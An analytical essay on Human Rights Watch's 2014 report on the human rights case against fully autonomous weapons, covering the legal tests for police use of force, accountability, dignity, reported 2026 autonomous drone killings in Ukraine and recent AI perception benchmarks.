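# "Shaking the Foundations" (2014): the human rights case against killer robots

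## What is the report, and what did it add to the debate?

*Shaking the Foundations* is a 26-page report on the human rights implications of "killer robots", weapons that would pick out and kill people without a human making the decision. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses and presses governments to end them, published it with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 12 May 2014. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both organisations, researched and wrote the report. Three Harvard law students, Alysa Harder, Francesca Procaccini and Caroline Sacerdote, contributed to the research.

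Diplomats were due at the United Nations in Geneva the next day for the first multilateral meeting on these weapons, and Docherty addressed three recommendations to their governments. States should ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding treaty, adopt the same ban in national law and policy, and take human rights into account whenever they discuss the weapons in international forums. Only the third recommendation was new, since Human Rights Watch had been asking for the other two since 2012.

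### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

Human Rights Watch defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that would identify and fire on targets without meaningful human intervention. A remotely piloted drone doesn't meet this definition because a person, possibly on another continent, watches the video and decides whether to fire. The same drone would be fully autonomous if it could fire without that person's decision.

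The year before, Heyns (2013) had used a nearly identical definition in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*: a robotic weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense also accepted this definition. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, sorted weapons by the human's role. The human is "in the loop" with a drone, "on the loop" with a system they watch and can override, and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous weapon. Heyns doubted that supervision would always be effective, since a machine may decide in nanoseconds using information that its supervisor cannot access in practice. He wrote that the human is then out of the loop, even if the weapon is officially supervised.

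Autonomy here means that the machine works in an open, changing environment, unlike a household appliance, which works in a predictable one, and so its behaviour may be hard to foresee. It has nothing to do with free will, and people still set the machine's goals, program it and launch it. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "meaningful", but Docherty did not say how much of this human involvement would be enough to take a weapon outside it.

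### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought and applies only during them. International human rights law sets out what states owe to people and applies in both peace and war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction. The two bodies of law differ sharply on when an agent of the state may kill.

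Under humanitarian law, a soldier in battle who recognises a man with a rifle as an enemy fighter may shoot him at once, without waiting for him to raise it. The man must not be surrendering or out of action through wounds, and the shot must not do excessive harm to civilians nearby. If a police officer sees the same man on a city street in peacetime, the rifle is a reason for caution but not, on its own, a reason to kill him. The officer may shoot to kill only when nothing else will protect life, and must try less forceful means whenever they might work. The soldier mainly has to establish who the man is, but the officer has to judge what he is about to do and whether someone could talk him out of it, and that judgement is much harder to build into a machine.

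Human rights law still applies in war. It always forbids "arbitrary" killing, but in combat lawyers usually consider a killing arbitrary if it breaks humanitarian law, the law that governs war. The two bodies of law therefore tend to give the same answer on a battlefield, and the stricter rules of human rights law matter mostly outside combat. The line between combat and policing is not always obvious, since soldiers in a civil war may fight a battle and face a riot on the same day. In January 2012 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought experts to Geneva to discuss where that line falls within armed conflicts, and the ICRC's *The use of force in armed conflicts* (2013) describes their debates.

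### The debate before May 2014

Almost all of the early debate was about war. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on the danger to civilians in armed conflict and the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organisation. It called for a treaty and reported that many experts thought full autonomy could arrive in 20 to 30 years, and some thought sooner. In the same week the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force.

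The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, started work in April 2013. By May 2014 it had 51 member groups in two dozen countries. It sought a preemptive ban, before anyone had fielded the weapons.

According to CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*, Heyns asked for something less final, national moratoria on the "production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of the weapons until states had agreed on a framework for them. He also wanted a high-level panel to work out a policy. Heyns thought the weapons might comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, but put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy them. He presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. States had never before discussed these weapons in an international forum, according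 to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British disarmament group. The United Nations Association in Britain counted 26 states that saw a need for more debate. The British government held that existing rules were sufficient and opposed a ban.

By then the positions were fairly settled. Supporters of the weapons expected them to spare soldiers' lives, save money and process information faster than people can. They also argued that a robot would not attack civilians out of fear or anger. Opponents replied that a robot would not hold back out of compassion either, that it would lack the judgment the law relies on, and that there might be nobody to hold accountable for its actions.

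In November 2013 the 117 states that belonged to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. Campaigners had reason to like the choice of forum, because the CCW had banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army used them. But as Docherty pointed out in an article a month after her report, the convention is part of humanitarian law and applies only to armed conflict. A treaty made there could therefore leave police use of killer robots unregulated.

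### The gap the report claimed to fill

Human Rights Watch wrote that the debate had "largely ignored" the likely use of these weapons beyond the battlefield. It said local police might send armed robots after criminals or deploy them at protests and riots, and security forces might use them against a government's opponents. States hunting terrorists abroad might use them in places where the violence does not amount to an armed conflict. The same robots could serve legitimate ends or illegitimate ones, such as the violent suppression of peaceful protest.

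Human Rights Watch (2014) said in its press release that this was the first report to assess in detail the risks of using the weapons in law enforcement. The words "in detail" are needed because Heyns had raised the subject a year earlier, in four short paragraphs of his own report. He observed that armed drones had moved easily from recognised battlefields to other places, and he expected autonomous weapons to follow. He wrote that states could use them against demonstrators or in "wars" on drugs, and that the weapons would have difficulty meeting the stricter standards of human rights law. *Losing Humanity* had also warned that autocrats could direct the weapons against their own people.

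Docherty supplied the detailed legal argument. In about five printed pages of *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), she went through the UN's standards on police use of force and considered whether a machine could meet each one. Other chapters covered the right to a remedy and human dignity.

This made the weapons harder to defend. Even a robot that could tell soldiers from civilians well enough for a battlefield might still fail the stricter rules for policing, and nothing in its hardware would prevent police from using it. But a reader could accept all of that and conclude only that the police should not have such robots. Docherty therefore restated the older arguments about war, which she needed to justify a ban that also covered armies.

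### From precursors to reported killings

In 2014 Human Rights Watch stated that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", and gave two examples of precursors. One was the X-47B, an unarmed American prototype aircraft that had taken off from a carrier and landed on it by itself. The other was a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. It could identify people and shoot them, but a human had to give the order to fire. Heyns had noted that humans operated the sentry at the time, but that it had an "automatic mode".

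The statement that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist also depended on what counts as a target. Heyns listed Israel's Harpy, a fire-and-forget weapon that detects and destroys radar transmitters, and the Phalanx gun on American cruisers, which automatically engages incoming missiles and aircraft. Once activated, both select and engage targets without any further human decision. A weapon that would search for people in the same way did not yet exist.

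That weapon has arrived sooner than most experts expected in 2012. In the summer of 2026, journalists reported two incidents in the war in Ukraine, neither involving the police, in which drones with no link to an operator killed people.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published the first report of a test that had taken place about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and reports that the drones cut their communications link, searched for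 targets with onboard AI, and struck without human approval. There was no video feed, so nobody watched the attack. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The deaths are therefore inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards. The whole account comes from one man in the drone business, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He had a commercial reason to talk up the technology, but he was also describing something that his government's policy forbids.

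The New York Times reported the second incident on 24 August 2026. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a small model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's findings in *NYT* (2026). Operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and it could hold its course using terrain images stored in its memory. On the approach, software was meant to pick the final target from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies these as propane tanks, and adds that the drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of its target.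 The software was therefore aiming at a tank and did not select the three people who died.

The evidence that no human was steering the drones is fairly good, though it comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that flew together sent out no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, and they could read the code on the one from the Zaporizhzhia strike because the Russians had not encrypted it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian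 Civilians*.

Press summaries have tended to claim more than these details support. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the narrower claim, quoted in The Insider, that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described the human role precisely: "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim."

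If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test near Chasiv Yar fits the 2014 definition, because people chose a stretch of the front and the machines did the rest. The Zaporizhzhia case is less clear. The drone was an autonomous weapons system in the sense now usual at the UN, a weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data once somebody has activated it. But a person had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and Docherty's definition left open whether such a decision amounts to "meaningful human intervention".

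## Could a machine meet the legal tests for using lethal force?

Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty, "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The drafters considered listing the killings a state could lawfully carry out but decided against it, so the protection depends largely on the meaning of "arbitrarily". They took the word to cover unjust killings as well as illegal ones. States may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency that threatens the nation's existence.

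Docherty used two sets of UN standards to work out what "arbitrary" means for killings by police. The General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979, and a UN crime congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but both offer guidance on which killings are arbitrary. She drew three tests from them, and a killing that fails any one is arbitrary: force must be necessary, a last resort, and proportionate to the threat.

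### Three tests and one standoff

Suppose police arrive at a car park at night and find a man shouting and holding a kitchen knife, with his brother a few metres behind him.

**Necessity.** Under the 1979 Code, police may use force only when "strictly necessary". The 1990 Principles limit firearms to grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and allow police to shoot to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". So the police have to work out whether the man means to stab his brother, himself or nobody. A camera can detect the knife, but whether "stay back" is a threat or a plea depends on his tone, face and posture. Docherty argued that officers interpret these by relating to him as a fellow human being. She thought a machine was unlikely ever to do this, and so might identify a threat where there was none. The man might also behave differently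 in front of a robot, and look dangerous only because he didn't know how to act.

A police officer may shoot in self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend. If a man lunges at the robot and nobody else is within reach, there is no lawful reason to shoot him.

**Exhaustion of alternatives.** Police may use force only if other means "remain ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". They don't have to try every alternative, but they must rule out the ones that might work. Here they could keep their distance, get the brother away, ask the man his name and wait for a negotiator. The 1990 Principles stress training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation for this reason. Docherty thought it unlikely that a robot could talk someone down, and expected people to respond better to a human being anyway. She also doubted that robots could restrain people or take prisoners,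 and somebody would still have to handcuff the man if he dropped the knife.

**Proportionality.** Suppose that talking fails and the man moves towards his brother. Some force is then necessary, but police must keep it proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate aim, and must minimise harm. If a Taser would stop him, using a gun would be excessive. Docherty thought a machine would lack the judgment to weigh the man's mental state, background and demands in a situation that no programmer had foreseen, and the compassion that makes people hold back.

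All three answers can change within seconds. A shot that was lawful when the man raised the knife may be unlawful once he has lowered it.

### What changes in war

The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law determines which killings in combat are arbitrary, and Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, interpreted "arbitrary" the same way. Such a killing is arbitrary if it breaks the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to tell fighters from civilians, or the rule of proportionality. Proportionality has a different meaning in war, where it prohibits attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. The police in the car park had to match their force to one man's conduct, but a commander may lawfully launch an attack expected to kill bystanders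 if their deaths would not be excessive.

Docherty expected machines to fail these rules for much the same reasons. Fighters often wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge what people intend. A programmer also can't decide in advance how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a particular bridge.

The right to life therefore adds no separate test for the use of force in war, and the human rights argument adds most in policing.

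### Weapons that never refuse to fire

Docherty also expanded on *Losing Humanity*'s warning about autocrats. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, but a ruler with robots would not have to worry about that. The warning applies even if the machines make no mistakes, because they would be more useful to an autocrat if they hit their targets reliably.

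Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers and police have fired on crowds many times. People would still have to program, load and launch the robots, and some might refuse, but a ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), an update of the 2014 report, extended the argument to the right of peaceful assembly. People might stay at home just because they knew their government had such weapons. Protests are also hard to interpret, because peaceful marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and violent counter-protesters may attack them.

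### Does the law require human judgment, or only lawful results?

Much of this compares machines with police officers at their best. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, was Docherty's source for the argument about fear and anger. Heyns opposed full autonomy but took this argument seriously. He added fatigue and revenge as human failings, and called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". Ali and Ramamurthy (2025), in *Humanity at the Crossroads*, also want to prohibit the use of these weapons against people, but they report supporters' further argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and so no need to shoot first. This point seems to me especially strong in policing, where officers who have shot unarmed people often say they feared for their lives.

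Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in military law, went further in 2013, arguing that engineers could in theory build systems able to assess proportionality and deal with doubt about who is a civilian. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this argument, but Schmitt and Thurnher were writing about war, where the rules on lethal force are looser than in policing.

The UN standards concern whether there was a grave threat and whether lesser means would have been enough. They do not require a decision to come from human-like thinking. Docherty conceded that the law does not require compassion, although she said it helps people to comply. The same reasoning applies to identifying with a suspect. If a machine reached lawful decisions without thinking like a human, her argument from the right to life would fail, and critics would have to rely on other objections, such as dignity.

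Heyns separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". On the first question, he thought it unfair to demand perfection from machines, since people make a disconcerting number of mistakes. He proposed something like a Turing test, in which experts would compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which was which. Machines that consistently did at least as well as people would pass.

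Docherty's best reply is that lawyers judge proportionality in war by what a reasonable commander would have done, which she argued calls for ethical judgment. That is a good reason for people to set the standard, but it doesn't prove that a machine could never meet it. The harder, practical problem with Heyns's test is that nobody has correct answers to check a machine's decisions against in cases like the car park. Courts can spend months deciding whether a police shooting was necessary, and once the man is dead, nobody can find out what he would have done next.

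The evidence that compassion restrains people is also weaker than the 2014 report suggests. Docherty cited S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who wrote in 1947 that usually only 15 to 20 percent of American troops would fire at the enemy. She said the figures came from interviews with thousands of soldiers, and she attributed the low rate to an innate reluctance to kill. But the military historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of such statistics. An officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

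Even accurate figures would not have helped the argument much. The enemy soldiers were lawful targets, so holding fire against them is weak evidence of how often people refuse to kill unlawfully. Docherty cited Marshall through a book by Dave Grossman, a former army officer, who also wrote that training had raised the firing rate to about 90 percent by the Vietnam War. If he was right, armies can use training to overcome much of the reluctance to fire.

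### What AI can now do

In 2025 Human Rights Watch repeated that there was "little prospect" of an autonomous weapon that could defuse a standoff as a human could. AI has since become very good at the verbal part of that task, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert persuaders who had chosen their own issues, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. AI can also comfort people. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people responding to verbal harassment rated their ability to cope at 5.45 after reading AI replies and 3.83 after reading replies from human experts.

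These results are weaker evidence about the car park than they appear to be. The AI was more persuasive because it supplied a lot of information quickly, and coached experts could match it when it was limited to human speed and message length. A man in crisis is unlikely to want more information. He would also know that he was talking to a machine, and *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that most people feel significantly less heard once they learn that a sympathetic message came from AI. This supports Docherty's guess that people connect better with people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that those good at perceiving emotion often failed to stay empathetic through a conversation. In *DeEscalWild* (2026), a police application, AI instead plays an aggressive suspect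 so that human officers can practise calming him.

How well AI reads people depends on whether someone has already put the situation into words. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people. But the tests used written stories with multiple-choice answers, and the researchers left out a part of one test that covers recognising emotion from nonverbal cues.

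Models do much worse when they have to interpret the scene themselves. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models 522 questions about images and videos, such as why a person stops chasing a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. On social understanding, the scores were 89.1% and 46.1%. The researchers kept only questions on which all reviewers agreed, which favours people. Real standoffs are often more ambiguous. The gap is closing quickly, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 30.0% overall.

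When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. Police officers make mistakes too, but a force that bought one system could repeat the same mistake at every standoff.

A lethal machine would also have to perceive things correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The test includes only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, so these figures are not an error rate for a robot on the street. But they show that a model with a high average score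 can still be unreliable.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, came closest to real policing. They ran AI systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. The best system misattributed 27.7% of utterances, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the footage. Every system did worst on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. In the car park, a system that misattributed speech could report the brother's threat as the man's.

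This was a small pilot that over-represented severe incidents, and Mustafa and Husain did not measure how well people do the same task. Some of the models already have successors. But the systems only had to describe recordings after the event, not act in time. On this evidence, perception is now a bigger obstacle than conversation, so a robot might speak to the man well and still shoot him because it was wrong about who had shouted.

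### How police have used armed robots

Police have already killed with a robot, but a person made the decision. In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them beside him.

In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances. Here too, a human would have given the order, and a senior officer would have had to approve it. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests.

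Neither case involves a fully autonomous weapon, so we can't learn from them whether a machine could apply the three tests. But they show that police can want lethal robots, as Docherty predicted. Remote control also makes the last-resort test harder to pass, because officers who are out of danger can often wait.

### The precautionary argument

Docherty accepted that nobody could know where science would lead. She responded by invoking the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, governments should not delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. As evidence of the uncertainty, she cited a 2013 letter in which more than 270 roboticists, AI experts and other scientists doubted that the technology would ever be good enough.

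The letter is weak evidence today because AI has improved so much since 2013. The precautionary principle doesn't depend on the letter's forecast, since it requires only uncertainty and a serious danger. But it doesn't necessarily require a ban. A moratorium like the one Heyns proposed would also be precautionary, and so would a rule that a person must approve every shot. If Arkin is right, a ban could also lead to more civilian deaths by keeping out weapons that might kill fewer civilians.

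Docherty had two good reasons for urging early action. She expected states to deploy the weapons before the software was ready, and she thought governments would be reluctant to give them up after investing heavily. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which failed to get round a building, supports her first concern. The case for precaution is strongest in policing, where it would interfere least with existing work. A rule that a human must give the order to kill would not have prevented anything police did in Dallas or sought to do in San Francisco.

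## Who would answer for a wrongful killing, and does killing by machine violate dignity?

Suppose the brother shouts a threat, and the police robot in the car park mistakenly attributes it to the man with the knife and shoots him dead. The killing was arbitrary, because the man was threatening nobody, but no one intended or foresaw it. His family can now invoke a second right, the right to a remedy.

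Article 2(3) of the ICCPR requires states to give victims of a violation "an effective remedy". The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who interpret the treaty, takes this to mean states must investigate allegations and bring the perpetrators of serious violations, including arbitrary killings, to justice. Failing to do so may be a separate breach of the treaty. Principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 also require states to punish the guilty and make reparation, which can include compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. In war, the Geneva Conventions impose a similar duty to prosecute war crimes.

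According to Docherty, accountability is meant to deter future violations and give victims the satisfaction of seeing someone punished. She argued that fully autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap", in which no court could fairly or practically hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing.

### Who could take the blame

Blaming the robot would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer and therefore cannot be punished or deterred. The police could scrap it or change its software, which might protect the next suspect but would not punish the robot.

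The police chief who sent the robot is a more promising defendant. If she sent it to murder the man, she is guilty, as she would be with any other weapon. Otherwise prosecutors would have to rely on superior responsibility, also called command responsibility. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police use of force, superiors are responsible if they knew or should have known that officers under their command were using unlawful force, and did not do everything in their power to "prevent, suppress or report" it. The military version covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

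Docherty expected this doctrine to fail at each step. The chief might not have known what the robot would do, because its behaviour depends on circumstances nobody foresaw and she may not understand the technology. She could not have prevented what she did not foresee, and she could not punish the robot afterwards.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a fuller study of the problem by the same two organisations, identified a more basic obstacle. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable only for a crime that a subordinate has committed, and a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. A robot has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and on this reading the doctrine would never apply to robots.

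Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look, at least in policing. Under the 1990 principles, superiors should report unlawful force, and a chief can report a robot's use of force even if the robot can't be punished. Not knowing that a robot might kill unlawfully is also a much better excuse for the first killing than for the second. Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. It seems right that the notice should cover every such robot, because copies of the same software share its faults, unlike officers from the same academy, who may behave quite differently. A chief who then sent out an identical robot could hardly claim that she had no warning.

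The family might instead sue the programmer or the manufacturer. In the United States, two court rulings make this difficult when the product is a weapon for the armed forces. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from a helicopter crash in which a Marine died. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
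- the equipment conformed to those specifications
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) concerned Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down by mistake in 1988. Relatives of the dead sued the US government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that in authorised combat there is "no duty of reasonable care" to the people fired on, even civilians hit by accident.

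*Koohi* only partly supports Docherty's argument. It shows that a weapon can kill civilians unintentionally and leave their relatives with nobody to sue. But people decided to fire at Flight 655, and the relatives lost because of an immunity that covers combat whatever the weapon. Neither ruling would obviously protect a company that sold a robot to a city's police, because *Boyle* is about specifications approved by the federal government and *Koohi* is about war. Docherty's most concrete evidence of an accountability gap therefore comes from the battlefield, although her report was meant to bring policing into the debate.

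A plaintiff who got past immunity would still have to prove that the robot was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but Human Rights Watch argued that it could not so easily infer one from a civilian death, because humanitarian law permits some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. US courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated to judge by what ordinary consumers expect of them.

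Docherty had three further objections to suing the makers. Lawsuits could be unfair, because the makers might not have been able to foresee the harm. She quoted the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared holding them responsible to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. Lawsuits could also create a moral hazard, because officers might use the weapons more freely if they expected the makers to take the blame. And many victims could not afford to sue.

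Sparrow's comparison understates manufacturers' responsibility, since they can test a product before they sell it and recall it if it proves dangerous. The point about cost is stronger, because a lawsuit over a robot's software would need expert witnesses, and in military cases the government would probably plead state secrecy.

### Would other kinds of liability close the gap?

Docherty concentrated on individuals and companies, but the ICCPR binds states. The state whose police sent the robot owes the family reparation, no matter who or what fired the shot. In 2015 Human Rights Watch accepted that lawyers could assign this responsibility "relatively easily", but argued that state responsibility may change a country's conduct without punishing the person who did wrong.

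Relatives of those killed on Flight 655 lost in court, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran. No court punished anyone. Victims cannot count on a settlement like that, and the US government has kept its immunity in its own courts for policy decisions, wartime combat and harm that arises abroad. But a government could narrow those immunities without banning any weapon.

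Prosecutors could also charge people with deploying a robot recklessly. *Mind the Gap* treats recklessness and negligence mainly as grounds for civil suits, but many countries make it a crime to kill someone through recklessness or gross negligence. If testers had told the chief that her robot often confused one speaker with another, as even the best system did in the British body-camera pilot, she could face charges for sending it into a shouting match.

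Blame is harder to assign when a well-tested robot seldom errs, because sending it may have been reasonable, in which case nobody is at fault. But a human officer who shoots because of an honest and reasonable mistake will often escape conviction too. Human Rights Watch compared the robot to a soldier who commits a crime and is liable for it even if his commander knew nothing, but most of a robot's errors will look more like the officer's mistake. The accountability gap specific to robots is therefore narrower than Docherty suggested. It covers acts that would be criminal if a person had done them, such as shooting someone who has plainly surrendered, when nobody was reckless in sending the machine.

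A third option is strict liability, under which the family would not have to prove fault. Human Rights Watch considered a version in which the government that used the weapon would pay anyone who could prove harm, as in schemes for people injured by vaccines. It doubted that many governments would agree to this, or that the weapons were valuable enough to society to justify special treatment. Its main objection was that compensation is different from accountability, which also involves deterrence, moral blame and recognition that somebody wronged the victim.

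This argument is convincing about blame and recognition but less so about deterrence, because a police force that had to pay for every wrongful death would have a reason to buy safer robots or none at all. Together, the three kinds of liability could compensate most families and punish people who had been careless, but if nobody had been careless, nobody could be blamed for the death.

That remaining case matters greatly to Heyns because he regards accountability as part of the right to life. He feared that armies would respond to a robot's errors by improving the technology instead of holding anyone responsible. In his view, responsibility depends on control, so when people have meaningful control over a weapon, courts can apportion blame according to how much control each had. A law requiring human control would close most of the accountability gap and could still allow a good deal of automation.

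Human Rights Watch added in 2025 that people cannot trace how "black box" AI systems reach their decisions, so operators could not predict or prevent harmful ones. This opacity would hamper many investigations, but it need not be the main obstacle. In the case of the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators could read the drone's code, and the main obstacle is that its operators answer to Russia.

### The argument from dignity

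Even if the state fully compensated the family and sent the chief to prison, the family might still think it wrong that a machine had decided whether the man should die. Docherty's two-page chapter on dignity is about this objection.

"Shaking the Foundations" begins its dignity argument with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which recognises the "inherent dignity" of every human being, and with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which derives human rights from that dignity. Dignity here means that everyone has a worth others must respect. The paper argues that letting a machine decide to kill conflicts with dignity because a machine can "comprehend neither the value of individual life nor the significance of its loss".

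For the rest of the chapter she relied on Heyns's 2013 report to the UN. Heyns wrote that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, and that machines "lack morality and mortality". He called this an overriding consideration and argued that if the weapons were morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The moral objection would therefore be decisive if it were correct, but this argument doesn't establish that it is.

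In 2017 Heyns gave his reasons more fully. He argued that whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in the abstract to kill people. He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which many lawyers regard as a violation of the right to life because it prevents the judge from considering the particular person. The victim also loses any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a crippled American bomber, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns argued that a human who may lawfully kill can still decide not to, and that a fully autonomous weapon removes this second barrier to killing. He thought it also diminished the people in whose name it killed, because they gave up making a moral choice.

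Human Rights Watch's 2025 update, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, expanded the two pages into a chapter with three arguments. First, nobody can program a machine to value human life, so it never faces the anguish of deciding to take one. Second, it has no compassion to restrain it from killing. Third, it reduces people to data, because developers turn potential targets into data points long before an attack, when nobody is considering any particular person's life.

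Human Rights Watch said that dignity depends on the process behind the use of force and not only on its consequences, so the objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors. The argument about compassion doesn't fit this well, because it is partly a claim that compassionate people kill less, which is about consequences and has weak evidence. The other two arguments are about process, and better technology would not resolve them.

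### What philosophers have said against it

An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the worth of each person there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, armies have long been violating it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, by a scholar at Loyola University New Orleans, argues that critics need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity, and that they have struggled to agree on one.

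Heyns could reply that somebody in the artillery crew's chain of command applied their mind to this attack, at this time. But he also accepted that a human need not deliberate over every release of force, and a commander who sends autonomous drones to a stretch of the front has applied his mind too. The two cases then differ only in how much the commander knew about the people he might kill and how long before the attack he decided.

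Human killers often show no respect for their victims either. Heyns's own examples of treating people as objects were slavery, rape and massacre, all committed by humans. He answered that some people lack respect for life, but machines can never have it. This is a reason to prefer a decision-maker who might show mercy, but it does not help someone facing a soldier who shows none. It is also unclear whether anyone is entitled to mercy. The crew of the American bomber had no legal right to Stigler's mercy. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) sees the debate as largely about moral rights of combatants that humanitarian law does not recognise, and criticises the arguments for those rights.

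Concern for dignity might even be a reason to use the machines. In *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, Koch points out that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in misery, and asks whether precise ones that kill at once would be an improvement.

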